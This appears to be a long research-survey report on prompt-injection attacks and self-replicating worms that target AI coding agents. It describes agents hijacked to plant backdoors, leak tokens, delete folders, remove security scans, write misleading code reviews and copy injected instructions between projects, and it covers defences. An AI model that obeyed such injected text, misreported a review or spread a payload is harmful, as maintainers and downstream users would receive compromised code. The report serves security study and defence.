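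The researchers divided 136 open-source projects in nine programming languages equally among four agents: Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, OpenClaw with GLM-5.2, and a DeepSeek agent with V4-Flash. For each project, the researchers tried to plant a backdoor, tamper with security settings, steal data and delete files. They used fixed checks to determine whether the harm had occurred, and ran the same tasks on 80 clean projects to confirm that the attack was the cause.

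The attacks succeeded in 384 of 536 cases, or 71.6%. Backdoors succeeded most often, at 96%, followed by tampering at 79%, data theft at 56% and deletion at 55%. Claude Code had the lowest overall success rate, 64.7%, but the backdoor attack succeeded on all 34 of its projects.

These figures count a project as a success if any of up to twelve versions the program tried on it worked, so they don't give the chance that a single attempt will work. The program needed about five attempts per project for backdoors and eight for theft or deletion. This reasonably models an attacker who can practise privately on the same product, but not one who gets a single try.

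A payload hidden in the project's code creates the backdoor, and the agent triggers it by running that code, for example to test a fix. The payload then alters the login code or adds an administrator account. The attacker must therefore have put malicious code in the project folder beforehand. With a stranger's pull request, the checkout step does this before the agent runs the code. The alterations would become part of the project only if the agent, or the developer using it, committed the changed files and someone merged them.

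Yang and colleagues also replayed the 384 successful attacks on other combinations of agent and model. Data theft still worked in 59% of cases and deletion in 63%, compared with 44% for tampering and 36% for backdoors. The researchers also tested 20 of the poisoned projects on two commercial agents they had not used to develop the attacks, and 90% succeeded against one and 75% against the other. An attacker could therefore prepare a payload on one agent and have a fair chance of success against a project that uses a different one.

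In these replays, the model affected the success rate much more than the harness did. Changing the model inside the same harness moved the average rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness around the same model moved it by at most 9.1. Opus 4.8's rate stayed between 27.6% and 29.4% in every harness. The model mattered more because the agent in *Trojan Horse* has to notice that some code is malicious, which depends on the model's judgement. In GitInject, the harness was responsible for much of the problem because it presented the instruction files as the owner's guidance.

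### Reviewers that miss the flaw

An attacker who has written a malicious pull request may only need the reviewer not to mention part of it. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with a pull request to Flask, a popular Python framework for building websites. It added protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in. Sites usually prevent this by putting a secret token in their own forms and rejecting any request that doesn't contain it.

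The new code used an ordinary comparison to check the submitted token against the correct one. Such a comparison can stop at the first character that doesn't match, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker who measures these delays may be able to work out the token piece by piece. The standard solution is a comparison that always takes the same time. The new code included a comment that falsely described its comparison this way.

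The same pull request added a CLAUDE.md file instructing the reviewer to treat comparisons in security code as out of scope because a separate security team would check them. Claude flagged the unsafe token comparison when the file was absent, but with the file it described the comparison as appropriate and raised only issues unrelated to security. Of the three Claude models tested, only Opus 4.7 resisted the attack.

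The attack doesn't need a shell or a stolen credential because the harmful code is already in the pull request. The attacker only needs the review to leave out any mention of that code, and any agent that can write a review can do that. In this workflow, the agent could read the pull request and post comments, and it used both abilities as the maintainers intended. There was no suspicious command to block and no secret in the output to detect. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't help either, because an agent with only the tools it needs for reviewing can still write a wrong review.

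A timing flaw is subtle enough that a human reviewer might miss it too, and this example doesn't show that the same instruction would hide obvious malware. The new instruction file appears in the pull request's list of changed files, so an attentive maintainer could find it. The danger is greatest on projects where maintainers read the agent's summary and skim the code.

If the agent can also merge pull requests, the attacker may not need to persuade a maintainer. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes such an attack on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Normally, the agent reads a pull request's description and code and refuses to merge a malicious change. In the attack, the description imitates the format in which the agent's software records tool calls and their results. The model mistakes this text for a record of its own work and merges the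 malicious code.

Here the attacker gives the model false information about what has already happened, rather than the kind of instructions that most models resisted in GitInject, so training a model to refuse a stranger's orders may offer less protection. But the attack only works if the agent has permission to merge, which it doesn't need to review code.

### Agents that leak a credential

A leaked credential lets the attacker make the change without further help from the agent. In April 2026, Aonan Guan, with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published *Comment and Control*, which demonstrated an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent. According to Isbarov and colleagues, the malicious instructions were in pull request titles, issue text and hidden HTML comments.

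On GitHub, GitInject's attempts to steal credentials this way failed on every Claude and Gemini model in the study, although one succeeded against Claude Code on Hugging Face. The GitHub failures don't necessarily contradict *Comment and Control*, because the two studies may have worded their attacks differently or tested different versions. An attack that fails in one workflow can also work in another, so GitInject's results don't rule out these agents leaking a credential through a description.

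Not every leaked credential lets an attacker change the code. An agent's key for Google's models lets a thief run up the owner's bill but gives no access to the repository. The repository token that GitHub issues to a workflow lets an attacker change the code if the maintainers have given it write permission, but it expires when the job ends. GitInject counted a theft as successful once the token appeared in a public comment, and by then an attacker might have had little time to use it. Personal access tokens and package-publishing keys are more useful to an attacker because they can last for months and may cover several projects.

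This route has worked outside the laboratory, in the attack on Cline that ended with the tampered package. Isbarov and colleagues cite that attack as an example of prompt injection leading to credential theft.

Many projects automatically run Anthropic's claude-code-action. The security researcher RyotaK found a flaw that could have let an attacker put malicious code into the action itself. Roughly 30,300 workflow files refer to the action, though some projects pin an exact version and would not have received the malicious code. A single compromise could still have reached many projects without a separate prompt injection against each one, and the code would have run on machines that often hold a repository token and a model key.

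Vendors have fixed some of the known leaks, including the settings-file flaw in Anthropic's action. Isbarov and colleagues released their attacks after the agreed disclosure period ended. Maintainers who still run old versions of these workflows are therefore exposed to attacks that anyone can download.

### Setup instructions and the developer's machine

Developers often have long-lived credentials on their own computers, where an agent may encounter a malicious project without a pull request. In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, demonstrated that an agent can compromise a developer's machine by following a project's setup steps. Digital Citizen's *Researchers Show How AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Running Malware* describes a demonstration of this kind in which a clean-looking repository contained basic project files and normal instructions, and the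 malware arrived through a chain of ordinary-looking steps.

An agent is useful for setup because it reads the instructions, installs what they require and deals with errors. A person who checks only the files in the repository may find nothing wrong, because the malicious part can come from elsewhere during installation.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) compared how Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot handled poisoned setup instructions. In one test, the instructions named a package with a name very similar to a real one's. Cursor installed it in 28 of 30 runs, while Codex and Copilot almost never did. In Claude Code, Opus detected the false name in all 30 runs, Haiku in 23 and Sonnet in 19.

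The agents were worse at judging where a package came from. Almost every combination of agent and model installed packages from an untrusted server when the setup instructions specified one. Opus in Claude Code was the main exception. Many companies run their own package servers, which probably explains why the models treated such an instruction as routine. Claude Code asks the user to approve commands, while the Cursor configuration in the study ran them without asking. But an approval prompt helps only if the developer can recognise the wrong server in an otherwise normal command.

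Malware running on the developer's machine can look for credentials for other repositories. The attacker may then be able to change projects that have never used a review agent, which is the danger Lemmer-Webber described for people who had chosen to avoid these tools.

### What still protects a project's users

A harmful change still has to reach the version that people use. GitHub's branch protection lets maintainers block direct changes to the main branch and require approval before a merge. With these protections, an attacker who has hijacked a coding agent or stolen a repository token can usually only propose a change, which a reviewer must then approve. An attacker who steals an administrator's credential is more dangerous, because an administrator can change the rules.

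Required approval works only if the person approving a change examines the code. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) warns that coding agents introduce security risks in important files faster than human reviewers may be able to handle. Many projects already leave much of their code review to agents, especially when an agent also wrote the change. If a project accepts an agent's approval as enough, an attacker can satisfy the approval rule by making the agent miss a flaw.

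Maintainers can let the agent advise but not merge. Isbarov and colleagues found that this setting prevented automatic merging, but all four attacks on the agent's judgement still produced misleading reviews. The maintainer then makes the final decision with bad advice. A favourable review could even make matters worse if it leads the maintainer to read the code less carefully than they would have without it.

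Protecting the main branch may not protect releases. Projects usually mark each release with a tag, a label that points to a particular version of the code, and a rule for the main branch doesn't automatically cover tags. In GitInject's test-repair attack, the agent moved an existing tag to unreviewed code. Anyone who then downloaded that release by its tag would have received the unreviewed code under the old version number.

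Release signing can expose this kind of substitution. The maintainers attach a cryptographic signature to each release, and users can check it against the maintainers' public key. An attacker who moves a tag but doesn't have the private key can't produce a valid signature for the new code. This protects only users whose software checks signatures, and a valid signature proves only who signed the release. If a harmful change has already passed review, the maintainers will sign it along with everything else. If the project signs releases automatically, an agent with access to the signing key may be able to sign the malicious release itself.

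## How an instruction gets an agent to copy it

A prompt injection that steals a token or wins an undeserved approval can stop at the first project, because neither action makes another agent do the same. To spread, the attacker's text must make the agent carry out the harmful task and also copy the text to a place where another agent will read it. The request for a copy is often less suspicious than the harmful task, because people routinely quote emails, reuse templates and repeat licence notices. Most demonstrations so far have disguised the copying as this kind of work.

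### Morris II and its successors

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built the first demonstration in 2024 and named it Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm. They attacked AI email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up stored documents that seem relevant to a request and adds them to the model's prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the malicious text had three parts: wording meant to give it priority over the model's other instructions, an order to reproduce the text in the output, and the payload.

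The attack starts with an email containing this text, which the victim's assistant stores automatically. When the assistant later drafts a message, it may retrieve the poisoned email as background and include the malicious text in the draft, along with private details from the victim's mail. The recipient's assistant stores that message, and the process can begin again. Nobody has to click a link or open an attachment, but the assistant must store, retrieve and process incoming mail without asking anyone.

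Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested this on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. According to IBM's *研究者が生成AIシステムを標的とした悪意のあるAI「ワーム」を開発*, the instruction worked both as text and inside an image, and the models tested were ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaVA, an open model that can read images. The researchers ran all tests in a controlled environment, not on any publicly available email assistant.

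Others have since applied the idea to different kinds of text. Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari described "prompt infection", in which malicious instructions pass between the agents of a single system, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025). The security company Radware found a ChatGPT flaw it called ZombieAgent, which let an injected instruction persist in the assistant's memory or spread through the user's inbox. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. AgentHopper, a worm that targeted coding assistants, used git repositories to store and spread its payload. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) includes AgentHopper in a survey of 36 prompt-injection attacks, of which only three were worms.

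The security researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document as tiny white text on a white background. A reader can't see them, but Copilot for Word discards colour and font size before it processes the document. When someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file, which can then infect others. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and that two attempted fixes failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days, with no fix in place, but withheld the wording of the instructions. Unlike Morris II, this attack worked on a product that people already use, but both were researchers' demonstrations, not attacks found in the wild.

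### Where a copy can sit in a software project

An agent can copy an instruction into many places in a software project. These places differ in who can write to them and in whether an agent reads them without being asked.

| Carrier | Who can write it | Which agents read it | Do they read it automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and licence files | Maintainers, and outsiders through a pull request | Coding agents of the project's developers and of anyone who downloads the project | Not always, but an agent often opens the README when it starts on an unfamiliar project |
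| Code comments | Anyone who contributes code, including outsiders through a pull request | Review agents, and coding agents that work on the file | Review agents normally read the changed lines; other agents read the files they open |
| Agent instruction files | Maintainers, and outsiders through a pull request | Agents that start in the project's folder and recognise the file's name | Yes, before they begin the task |
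| Shared skills | Anyone who can publish to the library, which may include agents | Coding agents with a task that matches the skill's description | Yes, if the agent's software looks up skills for each task |
| Issue threads | Usually anyone with an account | Triage agents, and coding agents assigned to the issue | Triage agents do; a coding agent usually reads the thread once someone gives it the issue |

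An outsider's edit to a file reaches only the review agent and any other agent that checks out the proposed change until someone merges it. The same is often true of a copy that a hijacked coding agent writes.

Agent instruction files are the most powerful carrier because agents trust them, and the agents in *IssueTrojanBench* usually edited these files when a malicious issue contained instructions to do so. But most tasks give an agent no reason to edit them, so an unexplained change is likely to stand out. Source code comments are less authoritative, but a malicious one is much less conspicuous because agents routinely add comments when they write code.

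Posting to issue and pull request threads requires the least access. An agent that is only allowed to post comments can still leave a copy of the instruction there, and another agent may well read it. Many agent-written pull requests are already reviewed by a different agent, and an agent that revises its code in response has to read the reviewer's comments.

### A licence notice that spreads through a codebase

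*How Hidden Prompt Injections Can Hijack AI Code Assistants Like Cursor* (Schulz, Yeung and Bonner, July 2025) showed that a few hidden lines in a README could make the assistant in the code editor Cursor steal keys or run commands that the user had blocked. HiddenLayer, the security company that employs all three, considered the damage limited because each attack affected only one user or machine. In September 2025 it published the CopyPasta License Attack, a version that copies itself.

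HiddenLayer's researchers disguised the injection as an important licence notice that the agent must include as a comment in every file it edits. If a coding assistant reads the notice in a licence or README file and treats it as genuine, it adds the injection to each file it changes, whatever the developer asked it to do. Any agent that later opens one of those files reads the instruction too. HiddenLayer concluded that an attacker could spread an injection across an entire codebase with minimal effort and combine it with other malicious instructions.

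Disguising the instruction as a licence notice suits open-source software well, because many projects put such a notice at the top of every source file and a developer would be annoyed with an assistant that left it out. The agent can therefore copy the attacker's text just by making the subtle mistake of treating it as a real notice.

CopyPasta could spread an instruction from one developer's agent to another's, because everyone working on a project shares its files. It won't reach other projects this way, but people can carry it there unintentionally, since they often reuse open-source files and many licences require them to keep the licence notice.

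### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

HiddenLayer's researchers designed their disguise by hand. OpenAI's post "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", published on 25 September 2026, describes an automated attacker that found similar tricks. The attacker was a version of GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again.

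OpenAI gave the attacker the extra objective of making the target model repeat the injection on a public output channel, where others could read it. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that the attacks emerged in June, while OpenAI was using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the finding to 27 June, about three months before the post.

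In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book the next session. The email contained hidden instructions to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole original message at the end, with a technical-sounding reason for the quoting. The agent did both, so its reply passed the hidden instructions on to the recipient. Replying in Spanish is harmless, but an attacker could substitute a harmful task.

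In another example, the user asked for a spreadsheet made from a dataset and told the agent not to ask follow-up questions. The dataset contained a fake system warning, which led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In a third case, the false text imitated a compaction note, the summary that an agent's software keeps when a conversation grows too long for the model. After reading it, the agent removed a security scan from a build script, the file that controls how code is turned into a finished program.

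The most elaborate example took place in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent read a series of messages that each seemed relevant and gradually led it from the user's request to the attacker's. It then sent messages to people the attacker had chosen and reposted the injection. Each hop in what CBINEWS describes as a "multi-hop" attack was a step taken by the same agent, not the infection of another one.

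A GPT-Red-style model found the email and file attacks, which worked on research models of the same size based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack case, both the attacker and the target used GPT-5.5. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Cross and Antipov, 2026) also lists code comments among the channels through which the injections copied themselves, which makes the result directly relevant to software projects.

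Cross confirms that the published examples show a single agent reproducing an injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. The tools were simulated, and OpenAI reported no effects outside them. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than Morris II that a worm can spread, but it shows that an automated search can find convincing reasons for an agent to copy an instruction, so an attacker may not need a clever human to think of them. OpenAI has since added self-copying to the attacks it uses in training.

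### Skills that agents copy by imitation

Sometimes an agent copies malicious code because it uses existing code as a model for its own. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with coding agents that keep a library of skills. In the study, a skill is a small program that an agent writes for one task and stores so it can look it up for a similar task later. Some libraries also accept skills from strangers, and attackers already use this route. An audit of 98,380 skills in online marketplaces, cited in the paper, found 157 deliberately malicious ones, although it is not evidence of skills that copy themselves.

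The researchers placed eight malicious skills in a library with 232 harmless ones. They gave the agent 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues. For each task, the software found the five skills whose descriptions best matched the issue and showed their code to the model. The model wrote a new skill, which went into the library. The model could read the retrieved skills but not run them, so a planted skill could do harm only if the agent copied its malicious code.

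All six models tested added new malicious skills, in a share of tasks that ranged from 20.3% for GPT-OSS and MiniMax to 41.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nearly every copy ran and contacted the researchers' server. Depending on the model, the agent wrote 31 to 64 malicious skills, which brought the total to 4.9 to 9.0 times the eight that the researchers had planted.

To encourage copying, Wu and colleagues surrounded the malicious code with a "banner" of comments and structures that made it look like a required part of any skill. Without the banner, the attack's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 41.8% to 11.1%. More forceful commands to copy the code did not help, and on one type of task they reduced the success rate. The models seem to have imitated an example more than obeyed a command, so a defence that looks only for suspicious commands could miss the attack.

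Model size didn't predict how often a model copied the instruction. Devstral, with 22 billion parameters, copied it almost as often as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion. The attack also worked at similar rates in two widely used coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code.

The researchers obtained the study's highest rate, 86.7%, from Qwen3 by rewriting the planted skills' descriptions to match one type of task, and there were only 15 such tasks. When they removed both the banner and the malicious code from the planted skills, they still measured copying in 46.7% of these tasks, so the measure seems to count some harmless imitation too. The main experiment provides much stronger evidence, because the attack's rates were 18 to 32 percentage points above those of the harmless version.

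The main set-up also favoured copying, because Wu and colleagues selected issues that involved software tools and asked the agent to write a reusable tool for each one. On all 500 tasks in the collection, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 25.8%. Many coding agents don't write and store their own programs this way. The study excludes the written guides that Claude Code also calls skills, and external tools that an agent only runs.

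Removing the planted skills did not always end the infection. In a longer experiment, the researchers replaced half the library after each round with skills the agent had just written, and deleted the eight planted skills after the first round. By the fifth round, Qwen3 was still producing malicious skills in 68% of tasks, all descended from its own earlier copies. Gemma4 and Devstral also stayed infected, at lower rates. A maintainer who deletes only what the attacker submitted could therefore leave the worm in place.

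### A warning against copying

Wu and colleagues' countermeasure, which they call a counter-prompt, adds four lines to the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions from its operator). These lines tell the agent to distrust code labelled as mandatory or unchangeable and not to copy it. In the main experiment, the share of tasks that added a malicious skill fell to at most 1.8% for every model, and no copied code contacted the researchers' server.

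The rate stayed at or below 2.6% with other kinds of malware, with the targeted descriptions, and in the fifth round of the longer experiment, except in one group of 15 tasks where Devstral made a single copy (6.7%). The agents completed about as many tasks as before. But they copied fewer harmless helper functions, by up to 11.7 percentage points, which could be a nuisance in a project that wants new code to follow an existing pattern.

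This is a surprisingly large effect for four lines of text, especially since Zhu and colleagues found that security rules did little to stop agents from running poisoned code. This may be because the counter-prompt specifies the exact behaviour to avoid, while a general request for caution leaves the agent to work out what is dangerous. The rate stayed at or below 1.3% when Wu and colleagues reworded the attack and disguised the malicious code as something the skill needed. But they designed both the attack and the defence. They describe the counter-prompt as a soft control that depends on the model, and an attacker who knows about it may find a wording or disguise they did not try.

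Existing scanners were less reliable. A blocklist of all the planted skills' names caught none of the 275 copies because the agents had renamed them. A code scanner caught 85% of the copies, but only 7% after the researchers changed one line of the malicious code. A prompt-injection classifier flagged all eight planted skills, but also 47% of the harmless library.

Wu and colleagues therefore also propose keeping agent-written skills out of searches until a trusted curator has approved and signed them. This would break the loop even if the model copied everything in its context. It would not prevent harm from the first malicious skill, and someone would have to review the skills.

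### Why copying fails

A model often reads malicious text without copying it. In *EVOMAL*, at least one planted skill was among the five retrieved in 78.4% of tasks, but the models copied it in only 25.9% to 53.3% of those cases. Even without a countermeasure, most of the models copied the malicious code less than half the time.

Whether an agent copies an injected instruction depends heavily on what it normally writes. An email reply often quotes the message it answers, and a new source file often repeats the project's licence notice. But a review agent usually reads a long change and writes a few sentences about it, so the easiest thing for it to do with an injected instruction is to summarise it or leave it out. An attacker who wants a review agent to spread the instruction has to invent a reason for the review to contain it word for word.

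A paraphrased instruction can still work, as the reworded CLAUDE.md attacks in *GitInject* did, but it spreads only if it keeps both the task and the request to copy. If an agent keeps only the task, the next agent may do some harm but will not pass the instruction on. Malicious code is more fragile than prose because a small change can stop it from running. An agent that quotes an injection in a warning puts the full text where other agents can read it, although the warning should make them less likely to obey.

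A faithful copy may also end up where no later agent reads it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the malicious skills more often than any other model in the main experiment, but its infection disappeared once the researchers deleted the originals, because it had written skills for such specific tasks that the software never retrieved them for later ones. Qwen3 and Gemma4 wrote more general skills, which the software kept retrieving for unrelated tasks. Similarly, in an ordinary repository, an instruction copied into a comment won't spread if nobody edits that file, at least until an agent searches the whole project.

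A person may also notice the attack. A comment added to a source file appears in the list of changes, unlike a hidden comment in a pull request's description. CopyPasta would add an unfamiliar licence notice to every file the agent edited, which an attentive maintainer ought to question. The user in OpenAI's email example might wonder why the assistant had answered in Spanish. This protection is weakest where agents review other agents' work and no person reads the change before it is merged.

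## How copies pass from one project to the next

An infection can stay in one project for months without becoming a worm. Even if every developer of the leap-year library has an agent that loads the same poisoned instruction file, the payload won't leave the project unless something connects that project to another. Open-source projects have many such connections because they share maintainers, build on one another's code and accept changes from one another's contributors. Each time a payload passes to a new agent or project, it makes one hop.

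### Five links between projects

| Link | What must be true | Who or what could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer's token that covers several repositories | The payload can reach the token, and the token allows writing to the other repositories | Branch protection in the other repositories, or a maintainer who uses a separate token for each project |
| A package that others install | The payload gets into a published version, and other projects install that version | The person who approves releases, or developers who check updates before installing them |
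| A shared workflow or action | Other projects automatically run the current version of the shared copy | Maintainers who pin an exact version |
| A fork or template | Someone makes the copy after the infection, and an agent works in the copy | The person who makes the copy, if they read its instruction files |
| An agent that opens pull requests elsewhere | The agent includes the payload in its pull request, and an agent in the other project reads and obeys it | A person who checks outgoing pull requests, or a maintainer who must approve each run of the reviewing agent |

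A token is the most direct route to another project because the attack doesn't need an agent there. However, the token that GitHub issues to a workflow normally works only in that workflow's repository, so taking over a review agent may not give an attacker access to other projects. The personal tokens and login keys on a maintainer's computer are more useful to an attacker.

A package can reach people who have never heard of the infected project, because a typical program depends on many packages that its developers didn't choose directly. It can also carry malicious code to people who don't use agents, as Lemmer-Webber expected a worm to do. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026), the Miasma worm of June 2026 published 57 malicious packages while also writing itself directly into GitHub repositories.

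Agents may install packages that no person has chosen. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* reports that an Israeli start-up examined llms.txt files, which some websites publish to guide language models. On 120 sites, these files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names, and within an hour a machine that had run one of their packages contacted their server.

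A compromised shared action can expose many projects at once. In March 2025, an attacker tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, an action that about 23,000 repositories used. Many workflows refer to an action by a tag, so an attacker who can move the tag can change the code those workflows run. A compromise like this becomes a worm only if the malicious code uses its access to those repositories to infect other actions, packages or projects.

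Forks and templates spread copies more slowly. A template is a repository that people copy to start a new project, including any agent instruction files in it. If the maintainers later remove a payload from the original, it stays in copies that the maintainers may not know exist. Mycel Network claims in *We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus* to have found a repository of templates with hidden instructions that agents copied into the code they wrote. The repository had only one fork, and Mycel Network's own account appears to be the only evidence. Even if the claim is correct, it describes an attempt in the wild and does not establish that the instructions infected another project.

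A worm comes closest to spreading by prompt injection alone when it infects an agent that opens pull requests in other projects, because it then needs neither a stolen token nor a malicious package. Suppose a developer's coding agent is working on a calendar app, finds a bug in a leap-year library the app uses, and opens a pull request to fix it. If the app's repository contains a self-copying instruction, the agent may include it in the pull request, and the library's review agent will then read it. But most review agents only comment on pull requests in their own project and don't need to open one in another.

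### Write, re-read, act

Most of these links involve the same sequence of events. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, a paper from May of that year, write it as follows:

Wτ(f) ≺ R↑(f) ≺ Aᴴ

W is a write to a carrier, f, which can be a file, a memory entry or any other place where text persists. τ marks the text as tainted, meaning that an attacker supplied or influenced it. R is a later read of the same carrier, and the arrow means that the text reaches a model or another program that can act on it. A is an action, and H marks it as high-risk, such as running a command, changing permissions, messaging another agent or editing a file that agents load automatically. ≺ means "happens before".

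A harmless pull request can follow the same pattern. Suppose a stranger adds a line to the leap-year library's AGENTS.md asking for a full stop at the end of every entry in the project's list of changes. A maintainer merges it, which completes the write. A week later, a coding agent starts work on an unrelated bug and loads the file, which is the read. The agent fixes the bug, adds an entry that ends with a full stop, and commits the result. The commit counts as a high-risk action because it changes a repository that other people and agents use, although this change does no harm. The stranger has influenced what the agent writes without communicating with it directly.

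The chain breaks if a maintainer deletes the line before the agent starts, or if the agent can't take any high-risk action. It also breaks if an ordinary program checks the file and gives the agent only a fixed result, such as "valid" or "invalid". Zha and Wang call this an opaque read, because the text never reaches the model.

They argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing in systems like these, because an agent chooses its next action based on what it has read. A malicious line does nothing in a file that no agent opens, but it can change an agent's behaviour as soon as the agent reads it. Security engineers traditionally worry instead that writes will corrupt a system and that reads will reveal secrets. Weeks may also pass between the write and the read, so a filter that examines each conversation separately could miss the connection.

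Zha and Wang's test on one of their agent frameworks gives this argument some support. When they stopped the agent from writing files, the payload no longer persisted, but the agent still passed it on in messages. When they disabled messaging instead, the payload persisted but didn't spread. Taking away a review agent's write access may therefore not stop a payload from spreading if the agent can still post comments that other agents read.

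However, Zha and Wang did not measure how dangerous reading is compared with writing, and they acknowledge that not all reads are dangerous. A review agent also has to read strangers' text to do its job, so their proposed defence lets agents read new outside text but restricts what they can do afterwards. It also blocks them from re-reading tainted files.

### Three hops across three frameworks

Zha and Wang tested the full sequence on three open-source frameworks for personal agents, which they call Frameworks A, B and C because they are still coordinating disclosure with the maintainers. The agents run continuously, keep their notes and settings in files, and exchange messages with people and other agents. The tests used Slack and Telegram, with accounts and agents that Zha and Wang controlled.

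Each attack started with a single message from an ordinary account. The first agent saved the malicious text in a file of pending tasks, which the framework checks on a schedule. At the next check, the agent read the text again and posted it in a channel it shared with other agents. Another agent then saved it, and the cycle repeated.

On each framework, the payload infected a chain of three agents. It also completed a three-hop chain across different frameworks without being modified for each one. After the first message, it spread without any human action.

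In another test, an infected agent that could only handle files and messages passed the payload to one that could run commands, and the second agent did what the attacker wanted. A software project could have a similar pair, with a triage agent that can only post comments and a coding agent that reads them and can change the code.

Zha and Wang withhold the frameworks' names and versions, the payloads and the exact locations of the carriers, which is reasonable while users may still be vulnerable. But they also don't report how many times they tried each attack, how often a hop succeeded or how long the chains took. Three hops could be the usual result or the best one. They project that the payload could reach every connected agent within minutes if the scheduled checks are frequent.

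They also report 100% compliance for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, again without giving the number of runs. Both are older models, and GPT-4o mini also followed every attack in GitInject's table, so the result may not apply to the models that projects use now.

Zha and Wang also describe compliance only as "high" or "lower" when they compare payload locations. Their analysis program found 31 possible carriers in the three frameworks. Twenty-six entered the model's context as part of the current request, where compliance was high, and five as part of the agent's standing instructions, where it was lower. In GitInject, instruction files worked better than pull request descriptions. The two results are compatible because Zha and Wang compared two kinds of files that the agent treats as its own, whereas a pull request description comes from an outsider.

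### ClawWorm

The best source for success rates is *ClawWorm*, an earlier study by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (March 2026). They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source framework with more than 40,000 active agents that talk to people and to one another on services such as Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp. An OpenClaw agent loads AGENTS.md when a session starts and can also edit the file.

An infected agent presents the payload to a newcomer in a group chat as part of the normal setup. If the newcomer adds it to AGENTS.md, the payload runs at the next restart, and the file now contains instructions for the agent to pass the same steps to others. The researchers tested three ways to deliver these steps: a link to a web page, a malicious skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and text posted directly in the chat. They combined each with three payloads. One collected information about the machine,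 another wasted its resources, and the third fetched further instructions from the attacker's website.

In the first version of the study, the researchers ran 180 trials on unmodified OpenClaw, and the attack succeeded in 153 of them (85%). All 166 agents that they counted as compromised passed the payload on to every new agent they met. The gap between 153 and 166 suggests that 13 agents spread the payload without running it successfully. A later version of the study calls agents like these "asymptomatic carriers", and an operator who looks only for damage could miss them.

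Zhang and colleagues also followed the worm over five hops, and each hop succeeded 91% of the time. If every hop has the same chance, the probability that a chain completes all five is:

0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62

About 62% of chains would therefore reach the fifth agent, and the other 38% would stop earlier, even with very reliable hops.

In the later version, Zhang and colleagues report a lower overall success rate of 64.5% across 1,800 trials with four models. The rate was 84% for Minimax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for GLM-5 and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. The original 85% is therefore typical of the most compliant model tested, but not of all agents. The trials included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

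The route also made a large difference. In this table, the last column is the per-hop rate raised to the fifth power:

| Route | Overall success, four models | Success per hop | Estimated chance of completing five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | 81% | 96% | 82% |
| Link to a web page | 54% | 86% | 47% |
| Text posted in the chat | 59% | 74% | 22% |

The per-hop rates come from 30 chains for each route. They are probably higher than the overall rates because the researchers seem to have run these chains only on Minimax-M2.5, their default model.

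A skill or web page gives each new agent an exact copy of the payload. Text posted in the chat passes through a model at every hop, and its wording gradually weakens. Zhang and colleagues saw an instruction that claimed to come from a coordinator turn into a suggestion from a peer. Later hops should therefore be less likely to succeed than early ones, so 22% may be too high for the chat route.

Infected agents could make up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the extra attempts raised the success rate from 54% to 78%. Once the payload was in AGENTS.md, no agent removed it on its own, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

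Zhang and colleagues then tried the attack on Hermes Agent, a separate framework. Hermes scans skills before installing them, and its scanner blocked the original payloads every time. After they adapted the attack, 57% of trials succeeded, compared with 91% for the equivalent route on OpenClaw. Zha and Wang's payload needed no such changes, so how easily a worm can cross between products probably depends on the products.

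All of these results come from a laboratory, where OpenClaw agents ran on one machine and exchanged messages through simulated chat channels. The researchers infected the first agent themselves. They expect lower success rates in real channels, where other messages can distract the agents and people may notice a suspicious request. They told OpenClaw's maintainers and the model providers about the attack before publishing.

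### AgentHopper

The security researcher Johann Rehberger built a worm that spread through Git repositories. He developed it after finding flaws in several coding agents that let injected text run programs on a developer's machine. *AgentHopper*, an August 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how it works.

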